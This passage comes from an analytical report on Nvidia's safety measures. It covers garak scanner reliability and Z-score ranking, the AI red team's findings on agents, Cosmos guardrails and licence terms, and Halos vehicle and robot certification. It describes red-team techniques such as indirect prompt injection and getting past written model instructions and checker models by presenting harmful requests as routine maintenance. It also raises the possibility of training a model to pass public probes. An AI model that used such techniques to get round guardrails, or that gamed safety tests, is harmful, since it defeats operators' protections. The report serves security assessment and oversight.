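true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (7.55 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 3%. But someone has to label a sample of replies by hand to learn the error rates, and Derczynski and colleagues say precise measurement may require new labels for each model.

### How reliable garak's detectors are

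In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the detector. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI, collecting about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. They classified the same replies twice, first with garak's default detectors and then with Grok 4.1, a language model given a general definition of a successful attack.

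The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. They disagreed on 97% of replies in the category for misleading claims, compared with 1.3% in the one for continuing offensive text. The researchers estimate that the choice of detector can shift a reported score by up to 33% in either direction.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, and a general definition may not suit a specialised probe. Erez and colleagues therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the replies without seeing the earlier verdicts. Accuracy in the unstable categories, measured against GPT-5.2's verdicts, rose from 72% with the default detectors to 89% with the changed ones. They also compared a sample of GPT-5.2's verdicts with human labels and found it reliable. The weakness therefore seems real, although the exact percentages depend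 on GPT-5.2's judgement.

The likely cause is that 82% of garak's detectors follow fixed rules, such as searching for particular words. These rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they can give wrong results when a model changes its wording. If a detector treats any reply without a familiar refusal phrase as a failure, a new version of a model can get a worse score because it refuses more politely. This undermines comparisons between versions, which are otherwise one of the best uses of a scan. A developer can guard against this by reading a sample of the replies whenever a score jumps.

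### Ranking a model against other models

A failure rate of 3% may be excellent for a difficult probe and poor for an easy one. garak's *Calibration* describes how the tool puts the number in context, by comparing the model's pass rate with those of a reference set of recent models. The result is a Z-score:

Z = (model's pass rate − average pass rate) / standard deviation of the pass rates

The standard deviation measures how widely the reference models differ. If they pass 90% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a model that passes 97% gets a Z-score of 1.75. A score of zero is average, and a positive score is better than average.

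A model can have a good Z-score and still be unsafe. If the reference models pass only 40% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 60% scores +2 but still fails four times in ten. A model's Z-score can also fall when the garak team replaces old reference models with better ones, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Developers therefore need both the pass rate and the Z-score, and garak includes both in its summary.

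garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* goes a step further and combines a whole run into one rough number for risk. Derczynski and colleagues were much more sceptical of such comparisons in 2024, when they called it "pointless" to treat garak results as a benchmark. Users can configure each run differently, and a failure in one setting can be harmless in another. Swearing is a failure for a bank's assistant but perhaps not for a comedy app. Z-scores deal with some of this, because they compare models on the same probe with the same detector. A single number for a whole run brings the problem back, since somebody has to decide how much a swear word counts against a leaked conversation.

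### garak and other scanners

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared garak with three other scanners on four language models. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to measure how often each scanner misjudged an attack. The table gives their results for jailbreaks, the only category in which they tested all four scanners. The ranges cover the four models, and the last column shows the margin of error from the scanner's misjudgements.

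| Scanner | Developer | Prompts | Reported success | Reported success on GPT-4o | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | 802 | 39–73% | 55% | 11–17% |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | 251 | 45–51% | 49% | 11–14% |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 310 | 7–30% | 9% | 0–16% |
| Giskard | Giskard | 90 | 8–57% | 8% | 3–13% |

Jailbreaks worked on GPT-4o 8% or 55% of the time, depending on the scanner. These figures reflect the attacks and detectors as well as the model, so a success rate means little unless the developer also names the scanner, its version and its settings.

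garak had by far the most prompts, nearly 4,000 across all categories, and Brokman and colleagues rated its attacks the most effective. Its detectors were less impressive. In the worst case, they were wrong 37% of the time about whether an attack had worked. One detector was looking for a name followed by a colon, and it missed a successful jailbreak because the model had left out the colon. PyRIT and Giskard, which use language models as judges, were more reliable overall, but their judges sometimes misunderstood their instructions.

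This comparison used late-2024 versions of all four tools, which may have improved since. But the 2026 study found a similar weakness in a much newer version of garak. Both studies come from Fujitsu and share some researchers, so confirmation from another group would be useful.

### What a garak scan can and can't establish

A scan is a good way to test whether a model is vulnerable to known attacks. It takes little human effort, and a developer can repeat it after every round of training. If a change to the training data makes an old jailbreak work again, garak will probably detect it before the public does.

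garak is much weaker as evidence that a model has no serious flaws. Derczynski and colleagues write that no one can know all of a model's vulnerabilities, and they intend garak to support human testers. Because its prompts are public, a developer could also train a model to refuse those prompts and little else. There is no sign that Nvidia does this, but a good score can't rule it out. In 2024 the probes were also only in English and didn't cover problems in the surrounding software, such as weak access controls. Nvidia has since broadened its claims. NVIDIA's *How Agentic AI Enables the Next Leap in Cybersecurity* presents garak as a way to test agents for prompt injection, misuse of tools and errors in reasoning.

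Like other tests of refusals, a garak scan doesn't measure what an expert could do with a model. The malware probe, for example, tests whether a model complies with requests for malicious code, so a model that writes the code fails even if the code doesn't work.

These limits matter because Nvidia relies heavily on garak. In Nvidia's risk framework, Simkin and colleagues call it a "highest-priority assessment" before release, but they don't specify which probes Nvidia runs or what failure rate would stop a release. Nvidia's model cards also mention garak without giving scores. Publishing the scores would take very little work, since garak writes a summary at the end of every run. Nvidia could publish the garak version, the probes and the failure rates without including the successful prompts.

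Anyone with suitable hardware can download a Nemotron model and scan it without waiting for Nvidia to do so. Nvidia is also turning garak into a product for other companies. The product, NeMo Auditor, runs garak scans on any model connected to Nvidia's NeMo platform and is available in an early version with limited support.

### The AI red team and its method

Nvidia's AI red team was active by 2023, when it trained security professionals at the Black Hat conference, according to *AI Red Team*, Nvidia's list of the team's posts. Nvidia doesn't seem to have published the date it formed the team. Its introduction to the team describes the members as a mix of data scientists and offensive security professionals, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Becca Lynch, for example, previously worked on detecting unusual activity at the security company Duo. Derczynski has also written with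 the team, so its work overlaps somewhat with garak.

The team's published method covers the whole life of an AI system, from the first discussions and data collection to its retirement. It divides an assessment into four parts:

1. Reconnaissance: learning how the system is built and how an attacker might reach it.
2. Technical vulnerabilities: ordinary software flaws, such as a server without a password.
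3. Model vulnerabilities: attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning its training data or working out whether a particular person's record was in that data.
4. Harm and abuse: ways in which people could misuse the model, or in which its biases could hurt them.

The team looks for three kinds of risk to the organisation. A technical risk is that an attacker compromises the system, a reputational risk is that the model's behaviour embarrasses the company, and a compliance risk is that the company breaks a rule and is penalised. A single flaw can create all three. If an attacker steals medical records through a hospital's chatbot, the hospital faces a security breach, bad publicity and perhaps a fine.

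Nvidia also suggests exercises in which staff talk through an imagined incident. In one, someone is scanning the internal network from the server that runs a language model. Staff discuss whether a technical flaw was the cause, whether the incident affects any AI development, and who is responsible for the models and would notice if someone had changed them. This is useful because different teams often run the server and train the model.

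Most of this is information security, which protects an organisation and its systems. The fourth part of the method could include dangerous-capability evaluations, but Nvidia's introduction doesn't describe such a test or define a level of capability that would be too dangerous.

### The team's findings on applications and agents

By 2024, Nvidia's security staff had helped test dozens of systems built on language models. TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024) reports that Richard Harang, who presented the findings, saw two main problems: insecure plugins (which connect a model to other software) and indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions). Both became more serious as companies gave agents more tools.

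In October 2025, NVIDIA published the team's three most significant findings from its assessments of AI applications before they went into use.

- Some applications ran code that a model had written without isolating it from the rest of the system. Developers should have the model choose from a fixed list of permitted functions, or run its code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage.
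- Some applications copied company documents into a database for the model to search, but didn't copy the access permissions correctly. Employees could then read documents through the chatbot that they couldn't open themselves.
- Some applications displayed images and links from a model's replies automatically. Loading an image means contacting the server that holds it, and this can leak private data if an attacker controls the address. Developers should allow images only from approved sites.

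These are mostly failures of ordinary software design. A better-behaved model would make some of them harder to exploit but wouldn't fix them.

The team's January 2026 guidance, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, covers coding agents, which run commands with the same permissions as the programmer. It lists three mandatory controls, which block connections to arbitrary websites, file writes outside the agent's workspace, and changes to the agent's own configuration files. The operating system should enforce these controls, because an agent's own software can check a command before it runs but can't monitor what the command does afterwards.

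Many companies instead ask the programmer to approve each action. The team warns that people get used to clicking "yes". It recommends letting the agent work freely inside its workspace and asking only about unusual actions, so that the programmer sees few requests and has time to read them. The software should ask again each time one comes up, because an approval remembered from a legitimate task could later help an attacker. Others have taken up this advice, including Dartmouth, whose guide for its developers, *Securing Agentic Workflows*, calls the same three controls non-negotiable.

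In July 2026 the team reported on six months of testing agents. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the agents the team exploited usually had the same four weaknesses: anyone could talk to them, they could run arbitrary code, they could connect to any outside server, and they could read passwords and access keys. Some held one employee's credentials but took instructions from anybody on the internal network.

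The most common defence the team met was a written instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking its inputs or outputs. The team regularly got past both, for example by presenting a harmful request as routine maintenance. They found recent frontier models harder to manipulate, but still subverted nearly all of them given enough time and skill. Nvidia concludes that the main defences must be outside the model's control.

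The results also show why a company needs several of these defences. When a network restriction stopped an agent from sending data to an outside server, the testers' attacks became slower and less reliable. But the testers could still persuade some agents to type out a password in the chat, so the company also has to keep the password out of the agent's reach.

Many of the rails in NeMo Guardrails also use a model to judge text. Such rails can reduce ordinary misbehaviour, but the red team's experience suggests that a company shouldn't rely on them to protect its passwords. Nvidia doesn't report how many agents the team tested or how many it broke into, so readers can learn which weaknesses recur but not how common they are.

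### Does the red team test Nemotron?

Nvidia's human testers may well attack Nemotron models before release. Simkin and colleagues write that expert red teamers try to make a frontier model produce harmful output and attack each guardrail separately. Simkin and colleagues don't say whether these experts belong to the AI red team. Nvidia's Becca Lynch describes her work as securing "AI models and model infrastructure", which could include testing Nemotron or only protecting the servers.

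The team's published work is almost entirely about applications, agents and attack methods. The current version of NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* lists 16 posts from December 2024 to July 2026, and none appears to be a report on testing a Nemotron model. These posts therefore don't show that Nvidia tested Ultra or Super for dangerous capabilities. It may have done so privately. Some findings would be unsafe to publish in full, but Nvidia could still disclose that the testing took place, how long it lasted and what kinds of problems it found.

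The closest thing to a public result for one of Nvidia's own AI products is a test of an agent, the AI-Q Research Assistant. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports that Nvidia and the security company Lakera tested the assistant and published more than 10,000 records of attacks and defences. The records allow other researchers to check the analysis, and they give far more detail than Nvidia provides about attacks on Nemotron.

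Nvidia also seems to have much of the expertise for a harder test. Its July post advertises a Black Hat talk about attacking AI agents with a fine-tuned open-source model, which the talk's title calls "Frontier-Grade". If the description is fair, people at Nvidia have already trained an open model into a capable attacker. Doing the same to a Nemotron model before release, and measuring the result, would be close to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

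### How outsiders can report a flaw

Nvidia's framework refers readers to the company's general page for reporting security vulnerabilities if an incident involves its models. The garak and red-team pages list their own email addresses, but these are for questions about the tool and the team's method. Garak users can also upload findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a non-profit public archive, though this doesn't oblige Nvidia to respond.

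A security page works well for ordinary software flaws. If a bug in NeMo Guardrails lets an attacker run code, Nvidia can fix it, and the flaw can get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the standard catalogue of such flaws. Model flaws are harder to handle this way. In September 2025, the red team published a post called *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. There is a reasonable case for this position, because a jailbreak usually has no single faulty line of code to repair, and a slightly reworded version may work just as well. But if model flaws stay out of the CVE catalogue, companies that use Nemotron need another place to learn about them. Simkin and colleagues suggest that Nvidia use its security bulletin to warn other developers about severe hazards. The bulletin could also keep these companies informed if Nvidia used it for less extreme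 flaws.

It is unclear whether Nvidia pays for reports of model flaws. Under the White House commitments of 2023, it promised to encourage such reports through bounties, contests or prizes. Shortly before signing, it had taken part in a contest at the DEF CON conference, where hackers tried to break several companies' language models, as well as NeMo and NeMo Guardrails. Someone who finds a flaw in Nemotron 3 Ultra three years after that event can report it through Nvidia's security page, but has no clear public assurance that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability or earns a reward.

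## Safety measures for Nvidia's physical-AI models

Nvidia built guardrails to prevent its Cosmos video models from producing harmful content, such as violent or sexual images. They screen both the user's request and the result. Nvidia's Halos safety programme aims to prevent cars and robots from injuring people. It began with vehicles and has included robots since June 2026. Nvidia mostly tests the guardrails itself, while outside bodies have assessed parts of Halos against published standards.

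### What the Cosmos models generate

Cosmos models are world models, which predict how a scene will develop. A carmaker can use one to generate thousands of scenes of snowy junctions without waiting for snow. Nvidia released the current family, Cosmos 3, on 31 May 2026 in sizes of 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. Cosmos 3 also produces text, sound and actions, such as the movements of a robot arm or the path of a car. The technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes a version that Nvidia trained further to control a robot arm directly.

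### How a prompt passes through the original guardrail

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, the paper that introduced Cosmos in January 2025, describes a guardrail with one stage before generation and one after. Suppose a forklift maker wants to teach its software to brake for people and asks for a video of two workers arguing until one shoves the other into a forklift's path.

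1. The software reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "workers" becomes "worker", and looks it up in a fixed list of objectionable words. A single match would reject the whole prompt, but none of these words is likely to be on the list.
2. Aegis, one of Nvidia's content-safety classifiers, judges the prompt as a whole. It might well class the shove as violence, and the forklift maker would then get an error message instead of a video.
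3. If the prompt passes, another model expands it into a detailed description of the scene. This could add something harmful, such as blood on the floor, so the text checks also cover the expanded prompt, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail*.
4. Cosmos generates the video.
5. A small classifier examines every frame. If it finds one frame unsafe, it flags the entire video.
6. A face detector looks for faces larger than 20 by 20 pixels, and the software pixelates them.

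Nvidia uses the stricter of two versions of Aegis, which blocks eleven categories of prompt, including violence, weapons, criminal planning and sexual content. Privacy isn't one of them, although the face filter gives some protection to people who appear in a video.

The single-frame rule makes the filter cautious but increases false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged one safe frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would reject about 10% of harmless 100-frame videos. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors would tend to cluster. Nvidia writes that it balanced the training data to limit both false alarms and missed harm, but it does not publish the rate of either.

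Developers of vehicles and robots have an unusual need for unpleasant scenes. One of Nvidia's sample prompts in the 2025 paper describes a pile-up on a foggy motorway. A filter that blocked crashes would make Cosmos less useful for teaching cars to avoid them, so false alarms can also reduce safety.

### The red-team tests

A dedicated red team tested the original system with ordinary and adversarial prompts. Trained annotators rated the resulting videos from 1 to 5 on several kinds of harm and marked where any unsafe part began and ended. By January 2025, the team had tested more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs and had also tested each part of the guardrail separately.

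NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* page divides this work into four kinds of test:

- plainly unsafe requests, of the sort an ordinary user might type
- attacks in the style of the research literature, some of them using garak
- harmful details that the prompt expander adds
- harmless prompts that lead to unsafe videos

Nvidia considers accidental unsafe outputs the hardest kind to test, because there is no fixed method for provoking them. The video classifier also matters most for these cases, because the text contains nothing for the text checks to flag.

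This is a substantial amount of testing, and Nvidia describes it in more detail than the content-safety tests for most Nemotron models. But the number of tests doesn't show how well the guardrail works. Nvidia could easily use the 10,000 labelled pairs to calculate what share of harmful videos the guardrail caught and how many harmless ones it blocked.

The evidence is also old. As of 1 December 2026, the page for the Cosmos 3 reasoner still gave the January 2025 figure of 10,000 pairs. That figure comes from tests of generated videos, but the reasoner produces text. In the Cosmos 3 model card, Nvidia mentions red-team testing across generation, reasoning, audio and action tasks but gives no results. The table of contents of the *Cosmos 3* paper lists no section on guardrails or red teaming, though the 2025 paper had one.

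### What changed in Cosmos 3

Several software packages can run Cosmos 3, including vLLM-Omni, from the open-source project vLLM. The table compares the original guardrail with a copy of vLLM-Omni's code for Cosmos 3, so other packages may differ.

| Part | January 2025 | Cosmos 3 in vLLM-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Yes | Yes |
| Text classifier | Aegis | Qwen3Guard |
| Video content classifier | Yes | Off by default |
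| Face blurring | Yes | Yes |
| Can users switch it off? | No, according to Nvidia | Yes, with documented settings |

Nvidia's instructions for Cosmos 3 describe guardrails that screen prompts and blur faces, but don't mention a check on the rest of the video. The PyPI page for *cosmos-guardrail*, the package that users install, gives a similar description.

Replacing Aegis with Qwen3Guard was probably an improvement. Aegis was adapted from Llama Guard, which Meta built on Llama 2, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does better on text than even Nvidia's much newer Moderator. But a competitor's classifier now guards one of Nvidia's main open models.

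Leaving the video classifier off is harder to defend, because Cosmos 3 can animate a picture that the user supplies, and a text classifier can't check the picture. In the copied code, switching the video classifier on might not help. When it blocks a video, the code still returns the original frames and skips the face blurring. This may be a mistake that has since been fixed, and it rarely matters while the classifier is off.

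The guardrail doesn't check the sound or actions that Cosmos 3 generates. A content filter would be the wrong tool for actions anyway, because an arm movement that is harmless over an empty table can be dangerous beside a person. Nvidia warns in its model card, *Cosmos 3* (2026), that users shouldn't treat the model's outputs as physically accurate simulation or "safety-certified decision making". Robots and other safety-critical systems need further validation and their own guardrails.

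The model card also describes how Nvidia filtered the training data. Nvidia compared files with databases of known child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, ran classifiers for violence and other categories, and removed unsafe control sequences from robot data. Users can switch off the guardrail but not this filtering, though they can still train the model on the kinds of material that were removed. Nvidia acknowledges that no filtering at this scale catches everything.

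### Whether the licence forbids removing the guardrail

Nvidia once prohibited users from removing the guardrail, but it has relaxed the prohibition in stages.

| Date | Licence | Term on guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Nvidia Open Model License | None in the conditions of use |
| April 2025 | Nvidia Open Model License | Bypassing or weakening a guardrail ends the user's rights |
| By October 2025 | Nvidia Open Model License | The same, unless the user adds a "substantially similar" guardrail |
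| May 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 for Cosmos 3 | Probably none |

The conditions of use in NVIDIA (2024) covered copyright and patent lawsuits, but apparently not guardrails. The guardrail terms in NVIDIA (2025) were strict, with no exception for a developer who had a good reason. By October, NVIDIA was using the softer wording, which in its current form requires a replacement guardrail to suit the user's purpose. The forklift maker could then have replaced a filter that kept rejecting accidents with one designed for industrial scenes.

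On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence, for future releases of Cosmos, Nemotron and two other model families. Users can change a model freely, but they generally have to keep the licence and notices when they pass it on. The licence probably doesn't require them to keep Nvidia's guardrail, since it is written for any developer's models and Nvidia gives instructions for turning the guardrail off.

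Some of Nvidia's documents are out of date. On 1 December, it still described Aegis on the page for the Cosmos 3 reasoner and stated that all Cosmos models were under its Open Model License, which would end the rights of anyone who bypassed a guardrail. The vLLM-Omni code contains a similar warning. A company that bypassed a guardrail and read only these sources could believe it was breaking a licence that no longer applies to its model.

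The old clause would hardly have deterred someone making abusive videos at home, where Nvidia couldn't see them, but it did give a company with lawyers a reason to keep the guardrail, or later to build a replacement. The softer version kept most of that benefit while allowing legitimate uses, so dropping it seems a small but real loss.

The change could also affect Nemotron. Nvidia's old clause covered safety guardrails "contained in the Model", which arguably included trained refusals. If so, someone who fine-tuned those refusals away could have lost the right to use the model. Under OpenMDW-1.1, future Nemotron models probably won't have even this weak legal deterrent.

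Nvidia can apply more safeguards when Cosmos models run on its own servers. It describes identity checks, monitoring, rate limits and human review for these hosted models, but leaves users to watermark videos from models they download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's August 2025 risk framework, which lists the Cosmos guardrails among its safeguards. The quoted passage describes the old version of the guardrails, with Aegis and the video classifier, so the framework is out of date on this point.

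### The layers of Halos

Safety measures for cars and robots need to guard more against the system's own mistakes than against its owner's requests. Nvidia's Halos safety system starts with the hardware, because even an excellent model is dangerous if the chip running it fails without warning.

| Layer | Vehicles | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and computer | DRIVE AGX | IGX Thor, with a bridge that connects the sensors |
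| System software | DriveOS, Halos OS | Halos OS, built on Halos Core |
| Application | Driving software such as Alpamayo | The robot maker's software, with optional safety applications |
| Testing | Halos SAFE, which combines simulation and road tests | Help with preparing for outside certification |

One safety application for robots uses cameras mounted around a factory, so it doesn't depend on the robot's own view. If a worker is about to walk round a corner into a robot's path, the cameras can detect the worker first, and software can slow the robot down.

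NVIDIA (2026) names Agility as the first company to use Halos for Robotics. Agility makes humanoid robots for warehouses and factories, and its customers include Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories. Agility is incorporating parts of Halos into its own system for detecting people, so it remains responsible for how the finished robot behaves.

NVIDIA supports its claims for Halos with figures such as 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety and 7 million lines of assessed code. These figures measure effort, not how often a vehicle makes a dangerous mistake. The standards and outside assessments are better evidence of that.

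### What the standards would ask of a pedestrian detector

Take a model that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Four standards deal with different ways in which it could fail.

| Standard | Subject | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | If a memory error corrupts the model's output, will the car notice and respond safely? |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | Does the model miss someone pushing a bicycle in the dark, even when every part works as designed? |
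| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Did the training and test data include enough people like that, and is the remaining error rate acceptable? |
| ISO 21434 | Cybersecurity | Could an attacker alter the model or its camera images? |

ISO 26262 assigns hazards an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, the most demanding. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the accident. The formula in Nvidia's risk framework leaves out how serious an injury would be, so the standard is better for comparing hazards.

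Memory errors are fairly easy to plan for, because the chip can store extra bits that reveal them, or run a calculation twice and compare the answers. Failing to detect a cyclist is harder to plan for, because the computer is working as designed and both runs give the same wrong answer. Under ISO 21448, engineers therefore look for the conditions that trigger such mistakes, including ones nobody had thought of, and reduce the risk from them.

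ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for learned models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than rules an engineer can read. For the pedestrian detector, the developer might collect more images of cyclists at night, keep some for testing and have the car detect conditions unlike the training data. ISO/PAS 8800 dates from 2024, much later than ISO 26262. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before it has agreed on a full international standard.

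Robot makers use related standards, mainly IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 13849 for machine controls. New standards are coming for AI in safety functions and for robots that have to balance. Nvidia leads international work on IEC 61508 and on ISO/IEC TS 22440, the forthcoming specification on AI. Nvidia brings expertise to this work, but it is also helping to write rules by which others will judge its products.

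### Which certificates exist

Two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have done most of the outside assessments. The table combines the assessments reported in IT-Online's *Driving towards a safer future* (2023), by NVIDIA in January 2025, and in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* (June 2026).

| Reported | Assessor | Item | Result |
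|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | TÜV SÜD | Core development processes | Certified to ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| April 2023 | TÜV SÜD | Orin chip | Meets ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random ones |
| April 2023 | TÜV SÜD | Orin circuit board, and board and chip together | Concept meets ASIL D |
| April 2023 | TÜV SÜD | Drive OS 5.2 | Certified |
| January 2025 | TÜV SÜD | Engineering processes for chips, platforms and software | Certified to ISO 21434 |
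| January 2025 | TÜV SÜD | DriveOS 6.0 | Conforms to ISO 26262, ASIL D; certificate pending |
| January 2025 | TÜV Rheinland | DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software | Assessed against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics |
| June 2026 | TÜV SÜD | Thor chip | Inspected |
| June 2026 | TÜV SÜD | Halos Core | Certified to ISO 26262 |
| June 2026 | TÜV Rheinland | IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor bridge | Inspection under way |

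A process certificate shows that Nvidia's engineers have a sound way of working, not that a particular product is safe. A concept assessment covers a design before the product is finished. Orin has separate levels for systematic faults, which are design errors shared by every copy of the chip, and random faults, which are breakdowns in a single chip. A carmaker that needs ASIL D protection against random faults has to add something to Orin, such as a second processor that checks the first.

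None of these results mentions Nvidia's current driving software (Alpamayo) or its family of open robot models (GR00T). TÜV Rheinland's assessment of DRIVE AV comes closest, because it covered driving software and not just the computer that runs it. But DRIVE AV was then a "level 2+" system, which a human driver has to supervise. The assessment also predates Alpamayo 2 Edge, which Nvidia announced in October 2026.

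The table also lists no certificate for ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, the standards that would apply most directly to the missed cyclist. Nvidia claims more than 30 certificates and assessment reports, so some not listed in the table may fill some of these gaps. Nvidia usually names the assessor and the standard in its announcements but doesn't include the report, so outsiders can't see which weaknesses the assessors found.

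A certificate for Halos Core is still useful to someone who uses Alpamayo. If the operating system loses a camera message showing a pedestrian, even an excellent driving model can't use that message to brake. But the certificate is not evidence that the model recognises pedestrians.

### Nvidia's inspection lab

Nvidia opened its AI Systems Inspection Lab in January 2025 to check products that other companies build for its platform. ANAB, an American accreditation board, accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. At the launch, Nvidia listed all four vehicle standards above and several United Nations vehicle regulations in the lab's scope. ANAB (2025) extended the scope in June 2025 to industrial, robotic and agricultural technology.

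ANAB's accreditation means it found Nvidia's lab competent and impartial enough to inspect products. It didn't certify Nvidia's chips or models. The lab inspects products meant to work with Nvidia's own hardware and software. ISO/IEC 17020 allows this because it permits inspection bodies with different degrees of independence, provided they have safeguards for impartiality. Still, the lab's inspections are weaker evidence than inspections by a company with no stake in the platform.

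In the lab's official scope, ANAB describes the AI inspection as a "review of documentation", which limits what it can find. If a company makes cameras that detect pedestrians, the inspectors would check whether its records on training data, tests and known weaknesses meet ISO/PAS 8800. They can discover this way that nobody tested the camera in fog, but they may miss a badly designed fog test, which someone might notice by driving the car.

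According to NVIDIA, the camera maker gets a report and a certificate that a carmaker can use as evidence when seeking approval for the whole vehicle. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) likewise calls the inspection a foundation for future certification. Outside certifiers can then do their own checks. *Reynolds and Moore and RMAI Join NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* reports that one of them, RMAI, specialises in testing learned models and offers a score for their robustness. Such tests would examine the model more directly than a document review does.

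Accreditation also has to be renewed. A label in ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) suggests that the original certificate runs until 2 January 2027.

### Road tests and simulation

Nvidia argues that it is impractical for a carmaker to skip much of this paperwork and simply show that its cars rarely crash. According to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*, the company wants to demonstrate reliability on the order of one critical event in tens of millions of hours of driving.

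Even for the easiest version of this target, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a critical event to be 95% confident that such events happen less than once in 10 million hours. A thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about eight years to do that. The company would also want to update its software during that time, and then it couldn't be sure that the earlier hours still counted.

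Halos SAFE, which Nvidia announced in October 2026, combines simulation, hardware and software tests, road tests and monitoring of cars already in service. In simulation, engineers can repeat a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a bus, and change the weather or speed each time. Motor1 points out that Halos SAFE isn't a certification and doesn't guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

The reliability of simulated driving tests depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world. Nvidia announced new Cosmos 3 variants alongside Halos SAFE to help developers build and evaluate driving systems. In the Cosmos 3 model card, it warns that objects can disappear, change shape or collide unrealistically. A car would wrongly pass a test if a simulated child disappeared before the car arrived.

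In a small check of this kind in the 2025 Cosmos paper, annotators followed 157 objects through 20 generated driving videos and found none that did anything physically impossible, such as a person merging with a car. That is encouraging, but with so few videos, the true share of flawed ones could be as high as about 14%. Cosmos 3 may do better, and engineers can combine it with conventional simulators that follow the laws of physics. They would need to, because a target of one event in 10 million hours requires a simulator with very few errors.

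Evidence from public roads would be the best check on the simulations and certificates, but it is hard to attribute to Nvidia's technology because regulators usually approve, investigate and recall a carmaker's vehicles. If a Mercedes with Nvidia's computer fails to detect a pedestrian, the cause could be Nvidia's chip, Nvidia's driving software, another company's camera or the way Mercedes combined them. A recall would be evidence of a problem with Nvidia's technology only if investigators traced the fault to it, and a good safety record would be partly due to the carmaker.

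Some of the most ambitious projects have no such record yet. NVIDIA reports that the taxi company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo for its European robotaxis and wants at least 25,000 vehicles. Bolt plans to start collecting driving data in Madrid in 2027, if regulators allow it. Robotaxis have no driver to correct a mistake, so DRIVE AV's assessment as a supervised system is weak evidence of their safety.

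### How this compares with the assurance for language models

Nvidia's vehicle products get much more outside scrutiny than Nemotron does. Established standards define what a developer has to show, accredited companies check whether it has done so, and a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell the car. For Nemotron, Nvidia chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. The company evidently knows how to work with outside assessors, so inexperience doesn't explain why its language models lack a comparable audit.

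The difference is partly due to the products. A pedestrian detector has a single task, and missing a pedestrian is clearly a failure. Engineers can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which it has to work, then measure how often it fails. Nemotron 3 Ultra has no such fixed use, so the use-based ratings in Nvidia's risk framework suit vehicles much better than they suit Nemotron.

The vehicle standards are also written on the assumption that the owner wants the product to be safe. ISO 21434 covers attacks on a car by outsiders, but not an owner who wants to hurt people with it. A chip certified to ASIL D would run a model that helps design a weapon just as reliably as one that detects pedestrians. Copying ISO 26262 for Nemotron would therefore do nothing about dangerous capabilities. Nvidia could, however, copy the practice of having someone outside the company check the evidence against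 a requirement the company didn't set.

Anyone can download open robot models such as GR00T, or the version of Cosmos 3 that controls a robot arm, and run them on a cheap robot without Halos, a certified chip or any inspection. The damage is usually limited to what the robot can reach, so a single misused robot is far less dangerous than a model that could help with a biological weapon. But a hobbyist's kitchen robot would have none of the protection that Agility is building for its warehouse robots, even if both used the same model.

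## Outside tests of how safely Nemotron models behave

In late 2026, several companies measured how Nemotron models behave when users or attackers try to misuse them. Most of these companies are Nvidia's partners, and much of their work follows a list of risks that Nvidia drew up with Microsoft. Nemotron has no certificates comparable to those TÜV SÜD issues for Nvidia's chips.

### The enterprise risk taxonomy

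In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a guide for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. It divides the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias) and 30 narrower types, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). This taxonomy is on GitHub, where anyone can propose changes.

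None of the five categories is specifically for weapons, autonomy or loss of control. Weapons fall under a risk called adversarial misuse, which covers users who seek help with something dangerous. But the main published test of Nemotron for this risk measures whether the model agrees to help, not how useful its help would be. Autonomy and loss of control are harder to place. One of the 30 types could cover an agent that ignores its limits, but this isn't clear from the category names.

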